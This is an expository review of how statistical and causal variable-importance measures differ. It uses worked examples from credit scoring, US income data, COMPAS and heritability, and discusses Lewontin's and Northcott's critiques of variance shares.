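Raskutti and colleagues prove that the functional and conditional senses agree when the outcome is an exact, sufficiently smooth function of the features and each feature can still vary once the others are known. The last condition fails if X1 always equals X2. The formulas Y = X2 and Y = ½X1 + ½X2 then give the same score to every real applicant. Each feature is conditionally irrelevant under either formula, because the other feature determines the score. But X1 is functionally irrelevant only under the first formula. The product-of-marginals indices for X1 and X2 are 0 and 1 under the first formula and one half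 each under the second.

An auditor who can run the program can tell the two formulas apart by entering unequal values, but the lender's records alone are not enough. When Herin and colleagues define what it means for an input to be absent from a model, they exclude such cases by assuming that no input is an exact function of the others.

An input's importance in the risk-based sense depends on the type of predictor used. Suppose X1 is uniform between −1 and 1, X2 = X1² and Y = X2. X2 has a total index of 0, because X1 determines it. But a linear predictor can predict Y perfectly from X2, and can do no better than the mean of Y from X1 alone.

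The causal definition of irrelevance is too weak for features that interact. If the output is the product of two independent fair coins, each +1 or −1, setting one coin leaves the output equally likely to be +1 or −1, so that coin counts as causally irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues nevertheless classify such features as causally relevant in their simulations. Their classification is more sensible, but it requires a stricter definition, such as the one in the axioms of Jung and colleagues, under which a feature is irrelevant only if setting it changes nothing, whichever other features are also set.

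Even the stricter definition compares distributions, not individual cases. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with a random secret key. The encrypted message looks like random noise whatever the text is, so no one without the key can detect any dependence between them. They argue that the text still contributes to the message because anyone with the key could recover the text, and the Shapley form of the intrinsic causal contribution (ICC) therefore gives the text a positive share. The argument is persuasive because somebody could hold the key, but it is less persuasive for a noise term that nobody could ever observe.

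A score of zero also does not always mean that a feature is irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a feature's contributions to a causal Shapley value can cancel because they are positive in some coalitions and negative in others. The variance version has the same problem. Suppose wealthy parents provide both schooling and income, and the lender deducts 0.6 points per unit of schooling, so that Y = X2 − 0.6 X1, with variance 0.64. Setting schooling raises the variance by 0.36 if it is set first and lowers it by the same amount if it is set after income. Schooling's do-based Shapley share is therefore exactly 0, although changing schooling would change every applicant's score.

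### Credit for inherited variation

In Gao and Zhao's example of a copied video, the dispute over inheritance becomes a choice between two people. Suppose the original video is an advertisement and the unauthorised copy is always identical to it. Customers see only the copy, and sales depend only on what they see.

| Measure | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Closed index | 1 | 1 |
| Total index | 0 | 0 |
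| Shapley effect | ½ | ½ |
| Proportional marginal effect | ½ | ½ |
| Product-of-marginals index | 0 | 1 |
| do-based Shapley share | ½ | ½ |
| Noise-based share | 1 | 0 |

People who agree on every equation can still disagree about the last three rows because they have different changes in mind. Replacing the file that customers see would change sales whatever the creator had made, which is a reason to credit the copy. But if the creator had made a different advertisement, the copy would have been different too, which is a reason to credit the original. The do-based Shapley share averages over the two orders in which the videos can be set.

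Gao and Zhao want to reward authorship, and the noise-based answer is right for that purpose, but it would be wrong for a platform deciding which file to take down.

Janzing and colleagues defend the noise-based view with the example of a driver who transports a bank's money. He could steal it, so intervening on his behaviour could greatly change the bank's revenue. But a discussion of what influences revenue would normally mention him only if theft had an appreciable probability. One would then add theft to the model as a noise term, and the driver would get a share of the variation in revenue. Likewise, a weather presenter would get a share of the variation in her broadcasts if she sometimes misread the computer's forecast.

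One measure based on ordinary interventions holds a feature's direct causes fixed and randomises the feature within the range they allow. Like the noise-based approach, it gives an exact copy no credit, because the copy cannot vary once its cause is fixed. However, Janzing and colleagues show that this measure, like asymmetric Shapley values, can change abruptly when a very weak arrow disappears, because one fewer cause is then held fixed. The do-based Shapley share avoids this abrupt change but gives credit to copies. The Shapley form of ICC avoids both problems.

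The two views of inheritance are easier to reconcile if one assigns credit to the arrows in the causal graph instead of the variables. Shapley Flow (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) does this while keeping the credit that enters a variable equal to the credit that leaves it. Janzing and colleagues show how to adapt it to noise terms and uncertainty. In the train example, 9 units of variance enter train B from train A, B's own noise adds 4, and 13 go on to train C. Holding B's delay constant removes all 13, while B's noise-based share counts only the 4.

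### Adding and dropping variables

Few analysts record every relevant variable, so it matters whether an input's share depends on which others they include. Most measures depend on that choice, but schooling's closed index does not, because it involves only schooling and the score.

Gao and Zhao's three coins, here called W1, W2 and W3, are an extreme case. Any two are independent, but each is the product of the other two, so the output Y = W2 also always equals W1 W3. The importance of W1 therefore depends on which inputs the analyst lists.

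| Inputs listed | Closed index of W1 | Total index of W1 | Shapley effect of W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 and W2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W1 and W3 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| W1, W2 and W3 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

Gao and Zhao prefer to treat the two formulas as different causal models, which make different predictions about what would happen if someone turned a coin over. If Y responds only to W2, and W1 has no effect on W2, turning over W1 does not change Y. The formula Y = W1 W3 still predicts Y correctly when no one turns a coin over, but it is wrong about the effect of turning over W1 while W3 stays as it is.

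A causal graph settles this case, but noise-based shares can still change depending on which variables the graph includes. If the railway has no records for train A, everything B inherits from A looks like B's own delay, and B's share rises from 4/14 to 13/14. Janzing and colleagues say their notion requires this change. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that an earlier author wrote most of a document will credit the author who passed it on. Without A in the graph, B's share is correct for the combined contribution of B and everything before it, but misleading as a measure of what B alone contributed.

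Leaving out an intermediate variable is less harmful. If train B is missing from the records, A's share stays at 9/14, and C's own share rises from 1/14 to 5/14 because it now includes B's. But in models with interactions, the Shapley form of ICC can change even for the first cause. Suppose schooling affects a person's starting salary, which affects her current salary. Schooling is a random factor with mean 1 and variance 1, and each later stage multiplies the previous one by another independent factor with the same mean and variance. The current salary then has a variance of 2³ − 1 = 7. Dropping the starting salary merges the last two factors into one with variance 3.

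| Schooling's share of current salary | With starting salary | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, Shapley form | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| ICC, causal-order form | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Counterfactual explainability | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The Shapley form averages over every combination of noise terms that might already be known. Merging the two later factors removes the combinations that contain only one of them. If the three factors were fair coins with values +1 and −1, and the output were their product, the merger would raise schooling's share from one third to one half.

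The last row follows from what Gao and Zhao call ancestral consistency, their result about sets that contain all their own causes. If such a set still contains all its causes after the analyst adds variables, the interactions within it also stay the same.

An added cause takes over part of the old share. For example, suppose schooling causes income and the analyst discovers that parents' education partly determines schooling: X1 = 0.6 P + 0.8 N1, where P is parents' education, standardised. Then

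Y = 0.6 X1 + 0.8 N2 = 0.36 P + 0.48 N1 + 0.8 N2

Parents' education has a share of 0.13 and schooling 0.23. Together they have the 0.36 that schooling had before.

The guarantee does not cover income, which is downstream of schooling. If the analyst adds occupation as a step between the two, some of income's 0.64 may move to occupation. The guarantee also does not cover adding a common cause of two variables already in the graph. If parents' education also affected income directly, the original graph would have been wrong, and the theorem does not cover how much the shares change when one corrects it. The change can be large. Schooling's noise-based share falls from 0.36 in the first column of the opening table to 0 in the last. Two graphs that give consistent answers may also contain the same mistake.

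In Gao and Zhao's income data, the Shapley value of sex varied more across graphs than its total explainability did, partly because of interactions. The interaction between sex and education makes up about a third to a half of sex's total explainability. Adding education to a graph that had only sex moves half of this interaction to education, which lowers the Shapley value of sex by about a sixth to a quarter.

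### Which measure answers which question

The four approaches answer different practical questions. The table gives the most direct measure for each, again with schooling first and income second.

| Question | Measure | If schooling causes income | If wealthy parents cause both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should we measure next? | Closed index | 0.36, 1 | 0.36, 1 |
| What does the function use? | Product-of-marginals total index | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
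| What would changing a feature do? | Variance removed by setting that feature alone | 0.36, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Where does the variation come from? | Noise-based share | 0.36, 0.64 | 0, 0.40 (and Z 0.60) |

None of these rows contains the Shapley effect of 0.18. Measuring schooling removes 0.36 of the variance for someone who doesn't know an applicant's income and nothing for someone who does. The average of these two values, 0.18, suits an analyst who thinks both situations equally likely, but most analysts know which one they are in. The do-based share of 0.18 has the same drawback for someone planning to change only schooling. Shapley shares are more useful when a fixed total, such as a bill, has to be divided.

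Other recent papers also start from the purpose of the analysis. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that when correlation lowers a feature's importance, the result is distorted only for some objectives. An analyst looking for unique contributions should want redundant features to score low. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) likewise treats added predictive value as often the right target for selecting features, but proposes a different measure for attributing a prediction to correlated features.

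Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should benchmark two methods against each other only if both target the same kind of irrelevance. In one of their own simulations, two chains, each of three features, lead to the outcome, and only the last feature in each chain affects it directly. SAGE, which computes Shapley values from prediction error, gave substantial credit to the earlier features. MinShap, which replaces the Shapley average with a feature's smallest contribution to any coalition, gave them none. They say that SAGE performed worst here, which is true if the aim is to find the features the function uses. But the earlier features are also causes of the outcome, so a score of zero would mislead someone who wants to change the outcome.

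In the running example, MinShap would give schooling 0 and income 0.64, the same as their total indices. For the product of two independent coins, however, it would give both coins 0 even though together they determine the product, because neither helps predict it until the other is known.

On real data, the choice of method can change which features a scientist investigates. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish two types of breast tumour from 300 molecular measurements on 461 samples, then applied twelve importance methods. MinShap gave every feature a score of zero, probably because the measurements overlap so much. Integrated gradients, which adds up a function's slopes along a path from a baseline input, ranked the protein beta-catenin highly because the predicted probability changes sharply with its level. The knockoff method, which tests for information that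 the other features lack, found none in beta-catenin but gave a high score to a microRNA whose level barely changes the forest's average prediction. A biologist who wants to know which features affect the forest's predictions would follow up the protein, while one looking for a marker that adds information to the existing measurements would follow up the microRNA.

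## What must be assumed to compute a causal index from data

Noise-based shares depend on structural equations, but an analyst usually has only a table of observations. To derive the equations from the observations, she needs a causal graph that omits no common causes, independent noise terms, and a rule for selecting one set of equations. Data can help assess only some of these assumptions.

### What fails without each assumption

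Without a causal graph, the same data are compatible with several values of a causal index. In the running example, schooling's share is 0.36 if it causes income and 0 if income causes it. An assumption about the form of the equations can sometimes determine the direction of causation. *Causal Autoregressive Flows* (2020) considers pairs of variables in which the cause shifts the effect and also changes the spread of the effect's noise. If the noise terms are independent and normal, and the function linking cause to effect is non-linear and invertible, the data determine which variable is the cause. The running example is linear, so this result doesn't apply to it.

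The graph must also contain every common cause. Suppose wealthy parents provide both schooling and income, and schooling itself has no effect on income. An analyst who has no data on parents and draws an arrow from schooling to income will compute a causal index of 0.36 for schooling instead of 0, and she cannot detect the error from her data.

Selection of cases can make the noise terms dependent, just as a hidden common cause does. Suppose schooling does cause income, but the lender keeps records only of approved applicants. An approved applicant with little schooling probably had an unusually high income for her schooling, so N1 and N2 are negatively correlated in these records. If the correlation is −0.5 and each noise term still has unit variance, the score 0.6 N1 + 0.8 N2 has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 − 0.48 = 0.52. The variances of the two terms sum to 1, almost twice the variance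 of the score, so they can't be shares of it.

Even with the right graph and independent noise terms, different equations can fit the same data and give different shares.

### Why knowing the function is not enough

Explaining a program's output is easier than explaining a real-world outcome because the analyst knows the output's equation exactly, the output has no noise of its own, and hidden variables can affect it only through the features. She needs only the features' distribution if they are causally independent, but if they affect one another, she also needs the equations that connect them, which the program's code doesn't contain.

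Gao and Zhao show this with a chain W1 → W2 → Y in which the last equation is simply Y = W2. Let W1 and N2 be independent fair coins with values +1 and −1. Two possible equations for W2 are

W2 = W1 + W1 N2 (multiplicative)

W2 = W1 + N2 (additive)

Under both equations, W2 is equally likely to be 0 or 2 when W1 is 1, and equally likely to be 0 or −2 when W1 is −1. The two equations therefore produce the same data and the same results in any experiment that sets W1. They differ in what would have happened to an individual case if W1 had been different.

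| Equation | N2 | Y if W1 = 1 | Y if W1 = −1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Multiplicative | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Additive | −1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The average difference is 2 under either equation, but the average squared difference is 8 under the multiplicative equation and 4 under the additive one. To get the total index of W1, we redraw W1, which changes its value half the time, so the mean squared change in Y is 4 under the multiplicative equation and 2 under the additive one. Dividing half of this by Var(Y) = 2 gives total indices of 1 and 1/2, respectively.

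The closed index of W1, by contrast, is 1/2 under both equations, because the average of Y given W1 is W1 in each and W1 has variance 1.

| Noise-based share of W1 | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Closed index | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ICC, causal-order form | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ICC, Shapley form | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Total index (counterfactual explainability) | 1 | 1/2 |

The closed index of W1 requires only the average outcome at each setting of W1, which can be estimated from the data. To compute the total index, we must also know how each case's outcomes at different settings are related, but nobody observes the same case at two settings. The causal-order form of ICC has a single value, as the closed index does, because it uses only closed indices of sets that contain all their own causes.

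### Should an index depend on the equations?

Janzing and colleagues found the same ambiguity with the exclusive-or of two fair bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This is the earlier coin equation W2 = W1 N written in zeros and ones, and W2 = N again fits the same data. When they measure uncertainty by entropy, the Shapley form of ICC gives W1 half a bit under the exclusive-or and zero under W2 = N.

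The problem does not depend on W1 and W2 being independent, as they happen to be under the exclusive-or even though W1 affects W2. Janzing and colleagues make this point, and Gao and Zhao's chain confirms it, since W1 and W2 have a correlation of about 0.71 there.

They grant that readers may find the dependence on the equations worrying, because the scientific status of counterfactuals is controversial. They respond with the example of the encrypted text, which contributes to the message even though only someone with the key can detect the contribution. Similarly, a noise term that is unobservable in one situation may still be observable in principle. Pearl defends the scientific content of counterfactuals in the same way.

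Even so, the defence doesn't help anyone find the right equations. An analyst with records of the texts, keys and messages could see the exclusive-or at once, but one studying incomes has no comparable records unless she can measure whatever the noise term represents.

### Rules that select the equations

Gao and Zhao obtain a unique answer by assuming comonotonicity, which requires a variable's potential outcomes under different settings to be increasing functions of one another. Cases then keep their ranks when a cause changes. The additive equation satisfies this, because Y is always 2 higher when W1 is 1 than when W1 is −1. The multiplicative equation violates it, because each outcome is the negative of the other. The data provide the distribution of outcomes at each setting, and comonotonicity pairs those outcomes by rank, from lowest with lowest to highest with highest. The graph and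 the joint distribution then determine every share, and here the total index of W1 is 1/2.

No sample can refute comonotonicity. Conditional quantile functions never decrease, and they can generate any distribution that fits the graph, so every such distribution has a comonotone model. Justifying the assumption therefore requires knowledge of the mechanism. A pay rise of the same percentage for everyone preserves their ranks, but a drug that helps some patients and harms others may change theirs.

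Additive noise is a stricter assumption, under which

X_j = g_j(PA_j) + N_j

If the noise is additive, a change in the causes shifts every case by the same amount, so ranks stay the same. The function g_j is the average of X_j given its causes, which regression can estimate, and the noise term is the residual. The residuals should then be independent of the causes, which can be tested. But passing the test doesn't prove that the equation is correct. In the coin example, the residual W2 − W1 is independent of W1 even if the true equation is multiplicative.

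Janzing and colleagues point out that estimating from a finite sample how a variable depends on its causes requires strong assumptions anyway, and that some methods produce structural equations as a by-product. But equations that describe the data perfectly can still be wrong about individual cases.

Saha and colleagues use a more flexible family. They put the features in causal order and write each one as a function of its own noise term and the earlier ones:

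X1 = T1(N1), X2 = T2(N1, N2), X3 = T3(N1, N2, N3), …

Each function must increase in its last argument. A causal normalizing flow is a neural network built from such functions. Because they are invertible, one can run the network backwards to recover the noise terms from observed features.

The recovered noise terms may differ from the true ones, but only in scale or shape. According to *Causal normalizing flows* (2023), when a flow separates the noise terms correctly, each recovered term is an invertible function of the matching true term alone. For example, the flow might recover the percentile of N2 rather than N2. Both carry the same information, so learning either one leaves the same uncertainty about the output. Saha and colleagues use this fact to prove that any two flows that match the data exactly give the same ICC.

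The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the true equations are smooth, invertible and in the increasing family. If the true equations are outside that family, well-fitted flows will agree with one another and share the same error. Suppose W1 and N2 are standard normal variables instead of coins, and the true equation is W2 = W1 + W1 N2. The total index of W1 is again 1. The increasing equation that produces the same data is W2 = W1 + |W1| N2, which gives a total index of 0.68 for W1.

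### Bounds when no rule is credible

An analyst who trusts none of these rules can still work out which values of the index the data allow. In *Heritability*, Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this for the contribution of genes to a trait, using the same comparison of hypothetical twins as Gao and Zhao. The data fix the distribution of the trait for each genotype, and only the pairing between distributions is unknown. The twins are as similar as possible when low values are paired with low values, and as different as possible when low values are paired with high ones.

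Let Q_g be the quantile function of the trait for genotype g, let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let G and G′ be two independent draws of the genotype. If no measured background factors are involved, the bounds on the total index are

lower: E[ (Q_G(U) − Q_G′(U))² ] / (2 Var(Y))

upper: E[ (Q_G(U) − Q_G′(1 − U))² × 1(G ≠ G′) ] / (2 Var(Y))

The factor 1(G ≠ G′) is 1 if the genotypes differ and 0 otherwise. It is missing from the printed formula, but twins with the same genotype and environment have the same trait, and Lei and colleagues exclude such pairs in their worked example.

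When the cause has only two values, both bounds are exact. In the coin example, the bounds are 1/2 and 1, so the additive and multiplicative equations give the two ends of the possible range. Mixtures of the two pairings give every value in between.

Measuring more of the environment can narrow the range. One of the models that Lei and colleagues study has the form

Y = 2 G E2 + E1

if we set its coefficient to 2. G is a gene that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and E1 and E2 are independent normal factors with mean 0 and variance 1/4. The gene never changes the average trait, so its closed index is 0, but its total index is 1/3. An analyst who observes only G and Y can place the total index between 0.13 and 0.87. If she also measures E2, the range shrinks to between 0.33 and 0.67.

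For causes with more than two values, the lower bound is still exact, but finding an exact upper bound remains an open problem. With three equally likely genotypes and a standard normal trait for each, the upper-bound formula gives 4/3, which is useless because the index can't exceed 1. The index can reach 1 in this case, since the three outcomes can be jointly distributed so that they sum to zero for every individual. Gao and Zhao add that there are no general closed formulas for bounds on interactions.

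### Grouping variables that share a hidden cause

Bounds on the pairing don't protect against a missing common cause. To handle one, Gao and Zhao propose drawing a double-headed arrow between each pair of variables that share a hidden cause, then treating all the variables connected by such arrows as one factor. They group the variables because we generally can't use the data to separate their interaction from the correlation that the hidden cause produces.

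The groups can grow quickly. If schooling and income share one hidden cause, and income and occupation share another, all three belong to the same group, even if schooling and occupation share none. The problem is worse when the outcome is a real-world event such as repayment. If an unrecorded illness lowers income and also makes repayment less likely, income belongs in the same group as the noise in repayment. The analyst can then no longer separate income's share of the variance from the part that the features leave unexplained. This can't happen with a lender's score, because its only causes are the features.

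### The estimation procedure

Once the analyst has chosen a graph and a rule, the calculation has the same steps for counterfactual explainability and for the Shapley form of ICC:

1. Learn an equation for each feature from its causes, for example by regression or with a normalizing flow.
2. Draw a full set of independent noise terms, compute the features in causal order, and run the model.
3. Redraw the noise terms of a chosen set S, keep the others, recompute every feature that depends on them, and run the model again.
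4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Half the mean squared difference between the paired outputs, divided by the output's variance, is the total index of S. This is Jansen's formula.
5. Repeat the procedure for the other sets the measure needs, and combine the results.

Saha and colleagues compute the closed indices they need by subtracting the total index of the remaining noise terms from 1. They use scrambled Sobol′ sequences instead of ordinary random numbers, which reduces sampling error by covering the space more evenly. For discrete features, they add uniform noise between 0 and 1 before fitting the flow, so that rounding down recovers the original value.

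They also give a shortcut for the causal-order form that avoids fitting a flow, but it doesn't work for dependent features. It replaces some features in one observed row with those from another. In the running example, this joins one applicant's schooling to another applicant's income. Since the score depends only on income, the two outputs it compares are independent, and the shortcut gives schooling a closed index of 0 instead of 0.36. To keep the dependence, one could estimate the average output given schooling by regression, or redraw income from its distribution given schooling.

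### Tests on three neural networks

Saha and colleagues applied the procedure to networks trained on three datasets. The synthetic dataset has 700 training cases and 300 test cases. Its three features, W, Z and X, are connected by linear equations with normal noise, and its outcome is a non-linear function of them. Auto MPG has 274 training cases and 118 test cases, and relates a car's fuel consumption to features such as weight and horsepower. COMPAS contains the records of 6,172 defendants, and the network classifies each by whether they should get bail.

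The true graph for Auto MPG is unknown. The researchers used a graph from earlier work, which was based on domain knowledge and queries to the language model GPT-3.5 about each arrow. For COMPAS, they based the graph on a published causal analysis of fairness.

To check the flows, they measured the 1-Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the generated cases would have to move to match the real ones. To check the attributions, they kept each method's top-ranked features, set the rest to zero, and measured how much the network's output changed. They summed this prediction gap over different numbers of retained features. Lower is better on both measures.

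| Dataset | Flow distance | Gap, causal-order ICC | Gap, Shapley ICC | Gap, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.56 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Auto MPG | 0.96 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.272 |
| COMPAS | 0.96 | 0.518 | 0.517 | 0.548 |

The uniqueness theorem applies only to flows that match the distribution exactly, so the distance between each flow and the real data matters. These distances are hard to judge without a baseline, such as the distance between two random halves of the real data.

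On the prediction gap, ICC ties with most other methods on the synthetic data and does slightly better than all of them on the real data. But this test involves setting a feature to zero while leaving the others unchanged, which changes the network's input and not the real-world quantity that the feature records. The effect depends only on the network and the feature values, so the test can't show whether the causal graph is correct.

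The test can even reject the correct causal ranking. Suppose schooling causes income, their correlation is 0.8 instead of 0.6, and the score still equals income. The noise-based shares are then 0.64 for schooling and 0.36 for income. If we follow this ranking by keeping schooling and setting income to zero, every score becomes zero. The average change is about 0.8, so the correct ranking fails. The product-of-marginals index passes perfectly because it ranks income first, and setting schooling to zero changes no score.

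The synthetic data allow a much better test, because the experimenters wrote the equations and could have calculated the true shares. Saha and colleagues instead note that both forms of ICC give W almost no share, which they consider correct because W affects the outcome only through X and Z. That reasoning suits an index of which inputs the function uses, but a noise-based share counts indirect effects in full. W should therefore get a negligible share only if its own noise has little net effect on the outcome.

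For COMPAS, one form ranked recidivism first and the other ranked it second. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each of three features. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.897 for age, 0.896 for recidivism and 0.891 for prior offences. These scores are nearly equal, and they measure how well each feature predicts the outcome rather than where the variation comes from, so they can't show which ranking is correct.

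### Income by sex, race and education

Gao and Zhao applied their measure to the logarithm of annual income. They used 36,566 American-born adults aged 25 or over from a 1994 dataset, split into eight age groups, and a random sample of 50,000 records from 2018. In their graph, sex and race have no causes, both may affect education, and all three may affect income. They assumed comonotonicity and estimated the conditional quantiles of education and income with boosted decision trees.

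In most age groups, the three features together explained between 10% and 15% of the variance in log income. Education's total share ranged from 5.4% to 15.7% and sex's from 1.3% to 9.3%, while race explained little or nothing. Sex explained less among younger people than among older ones, and less in 2018 than in 1994, which Gao and Zhao take as a sign that the income gap between men and women is narrowing. Education explained the most variance in the oldest group in 1994 and among people aged 40 to 44 in 2018.

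The results depend heavily on how the equations are estimated. With additive noise, education's share was in some cases only a fifth as large as with the quantile method. Additive noise lets a feature shift incomes but not change their spread, so it leaves out interactions with the unmeasured causes of income. With normal noise whose spread could vary, the share of sex was up to three times as large as with the quantile method, because the normal-noise method underestimated the total variance of income. Gao and Zhao prefer the quantile method because the actual income distributions are skewed and differ in shape between groups.

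Without comonotonicity, the quantile-based estimates become lower bounds. The table gives the bounds for three of the age groups.

| Age | Race | Sex | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 29 | 0.01 to 0.97 | 0.03 to 0.97 | 0.05 to 0.94 |
| 45 to 49 | 0.00 to 0.86 | 0.09 to 0.98 | 0.11 to 0.85 |
| 60 and over | 0.00 to 0.89 | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.12 to 0.88 |

The data alone therefore don't show whether sex or education explains more. The upper bounds are not exact, and values near them would require something very strange, for example that the best-paid men would have been among the worst-paid people had they been women. Few economists would believe that, but ruling it out requires an assumption about people's ranks. The estimate then depends on how strong that assumption is.

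The bounds also depend on the graph being correct. The graph omits family background, which plausibly affects both education and income. Gao and Zhao's grouping rule would then put education in the same factor as income's noise, so education would have no separate share. Sex is less vulnerable to this problem because it is fixed at conception, but the 1994 data cover only working adults. If sex and education both affect who works, this selection can make the noise terms dependent, even for a feature that has no causes.

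## Whether a share of variance can measure a cause

When causes are causally independent and do not interact, closed indices, total indices, Shapley effects and noise-based shares are all equal. An older objection, that a share of variance may not measure a cause's strength, applies even in this case.

Suppose a plant's height is Y = G + E, where G is the contribution of its genes, E is the contribution of its environment, and the two are independent. If both have a variance of 1, G's share of the variance in height is 1/2. If the weather becomes more erratic and the variance of E rises to 3, G's share falls to 1/4, even though one more unit of G still adds one unit of height. In a field of clones, G does not vary, so its share is 0, even though planting a taller variety would still produce taller plants.

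### Lewontin's objection

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Genes and environment work together like the second pair, so Lewontin thinks it absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

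The analysis of variance seems to avoid this absurdity because it divides the differences between people instead of one person's height. Lewontin objects that this answers a different question. The method expresses the environment's part in units of the trait, so a small part may mean either that the environment barely varied or that the trait barely responds to it. Someone who plans to change the environment needs to know which. Lewontin argues that they need the norm of reaction, the trait value that each genotype would produce in each environment. In a structural causal model, the outcome's equation contains this information.

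An example in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* (Lu and Bourrat, 2022) shows how much the norm of reaction can matter. The table gives the heights of two plant genotypes at three temperatures.

| Genotype | First temperature | Second temperature | Third temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| g2 | 27 | 20 | 13 |

The second genotype is 22 units taller at the first temperature but 2 units shorter at the third. If the genotypes are equally common at every temperature, the shares of variance depend on which temperatures the plants experience.

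| Temperatures in the population | Total variance | Genotype alone | Temperature alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second, equally often | 73.3 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| All three, equally often | 49.7 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Second and third, equally often | 13.3 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| First for 1/12 of plants, third for 11/12 | 11.3 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The plants respond to temperature the same way in every row, but the genotype's closed index ranges from 0 to 0.87. Total indices, which include the interaction, also depend on the population. Temperature's total index is 0.13 in the first row and 1 in the last.

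An analyst also cannot safely ignore interactions just because they look small in her data. In the first row, the interaction accounts for only 0.12 of the variance, yet the ranking of the genotypes reverses at a temperature those plants never experience. Lewontin suspects that such reversals are common. In an experiment on fruit flies, the effect of temperature on larval survival differed greatly between genotypes, and many of the survival curves crossed.

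He also criticises the idea that the genetic variance is what would remain if everyone had the same environment. With all three temperatures equally common, the total variance is 49.7. Keeping every plant at the first temperature would raise it to 121, while keeping them all at the second would lower it to 25, and at the third to 1. The average is 49, the numerator of the genotype's total index. The variance due to the genotype alone is 25, so the idea is wrong even on average.

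Lewontin allows one exception, when the norms of reaction are parallel. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and he says the distributions of genotypes and environments become irrelevant. This holds for differences in height, but the shares of variance still depend on the distributions. The norms of reaction for Y = G + E are parallel, and G's share still fell from 1/2 to 1/4.

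### Northcott's alternative

The philosopher Robert Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, agrees with Lewontin about interventions and proposes a different measure. He defines the strength of a cause as the difference between the outcome at its actual level, c1, and the outcome at a chosen baseline level, c0, with the background conditions W held fixed:

strength of C = Y(c1, W) − Y(c0, W)

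His example is a field in which a third of the plants receive expensive fertiliser, a third average and a third cheap, with mean heights of 80, 50 and 20. The plants are also divided equally among a genetically modified breed, a normal breed and an old breed, with mean heights of 55, 50 and 45. Fertiliser and breed do not interact. Fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variance in height and breed for 3%, so fertiliser seems to be the better investment.

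But a farmer can afford only certain changes. The table gives the effects of four possible changes on the average height of 50.

| Change | Gain in average height |
|---|---|
| Expensive fertiliser for 40% of plants, average for 30%, cheap for 30% | 3 |
| Expensive fertiliser for 50%, average for 25%, cheap for 25% | 7.5 |
| Modified breed for two thirds, the others for a sixth each | 2.5 |
| Modified breed for all plants | 5 |

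If the first change and the last cost the same, the farmer should change the breed. He couldn't make the right choice in every case from a single number for each factor, because the right choice depends on which alternatives he compares.

Unlike a share of variance, Northcott's definition also applies to a single plant. For example, a modified plant with expensive fertiliser is 85 units tall. With average fertiliser it would have been 55, so the expensive fertiliser added 30 units. With the normal breed it would have been 80, so the modification added 5. We can therefore compare the contributions of genes and environment to one individual once we have chosen a baseline for each, and Northcott rejects the common view that we never can.

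He is less convincing when he says that moving the fertilisers' mean heights closer together, without changing their average, would lower fertiliser's share but leave its average impact the same. If the means were 60, 50 and 40, expensive fertiliser would add 10 units over average fertiliser instead of 30, so by his own definition its strength relative to that baseline would fall. The average impact stays the same only if the baseline is something else, such as no fertiliser.

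### What heritability does and does not say

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance in a population that is due to genetic differences. Broad-sense heritability is the closed index of the genotype, while narrow-sense heritability includes only the variance that a sum of separate gene effects can reproduce.

Lu and Bourrat recount that in 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen concluded from the high heritability of IQ that genes mostly determine intelligence. Lewontin replied that a trait can have a heritability of 1 in one population and still change completely when the environment changes, since otherwise inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable.

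Heritability does predict the results of one kind of intervention. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on heritability, breeders use narrow-sense heritability to predict how a trait will respond to selection. If they breed from plants that are 10 cm taller than average and the heritability is 0.4, they can expect the next generation to be 4 cm taller than that average. Lewontin accepts this use but thinks it has little bearing on human welfare, because human genes change much more slowly than human societies.

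A high heritability can also include effects that few people would call genetic. In Lewontin's example, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and the discrimination lowers income, so economic success appears heritable. Noise-based indices give the same result by design because they attribute to a variable all the effects of its own variation. Lynch and Bourrat, in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, favour this approach when genes and environments vary together, and count any variance that genetic variance initially causes as heritable. This correctly identifies where the variation began, but ending the discrimination would remove the resulting differences in income without changing anyone's genes.

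### A counterfactual definition

Lei and colleagues use the comparison of hypothetical twins to define heritability as the total index of the genes. This index equals broad-sense heritability unless genes and environment interact.

The difference can be large for traits that people either have or lack. Lei and colleagues compare two traits, one that is the sum of two gene effects and an environmental factor, and one that appears only when such a sum exceeds zero.

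| Measure | The sum itself | Whether the sum exceeds zero |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow-sense heritability | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Broad-sense heritability | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Counterfactual heritability | 0.67 | 0.85 |

The threshold creates an interaction, because changing a gene alters the outcome only for people whose other factors put them close enough to zero.

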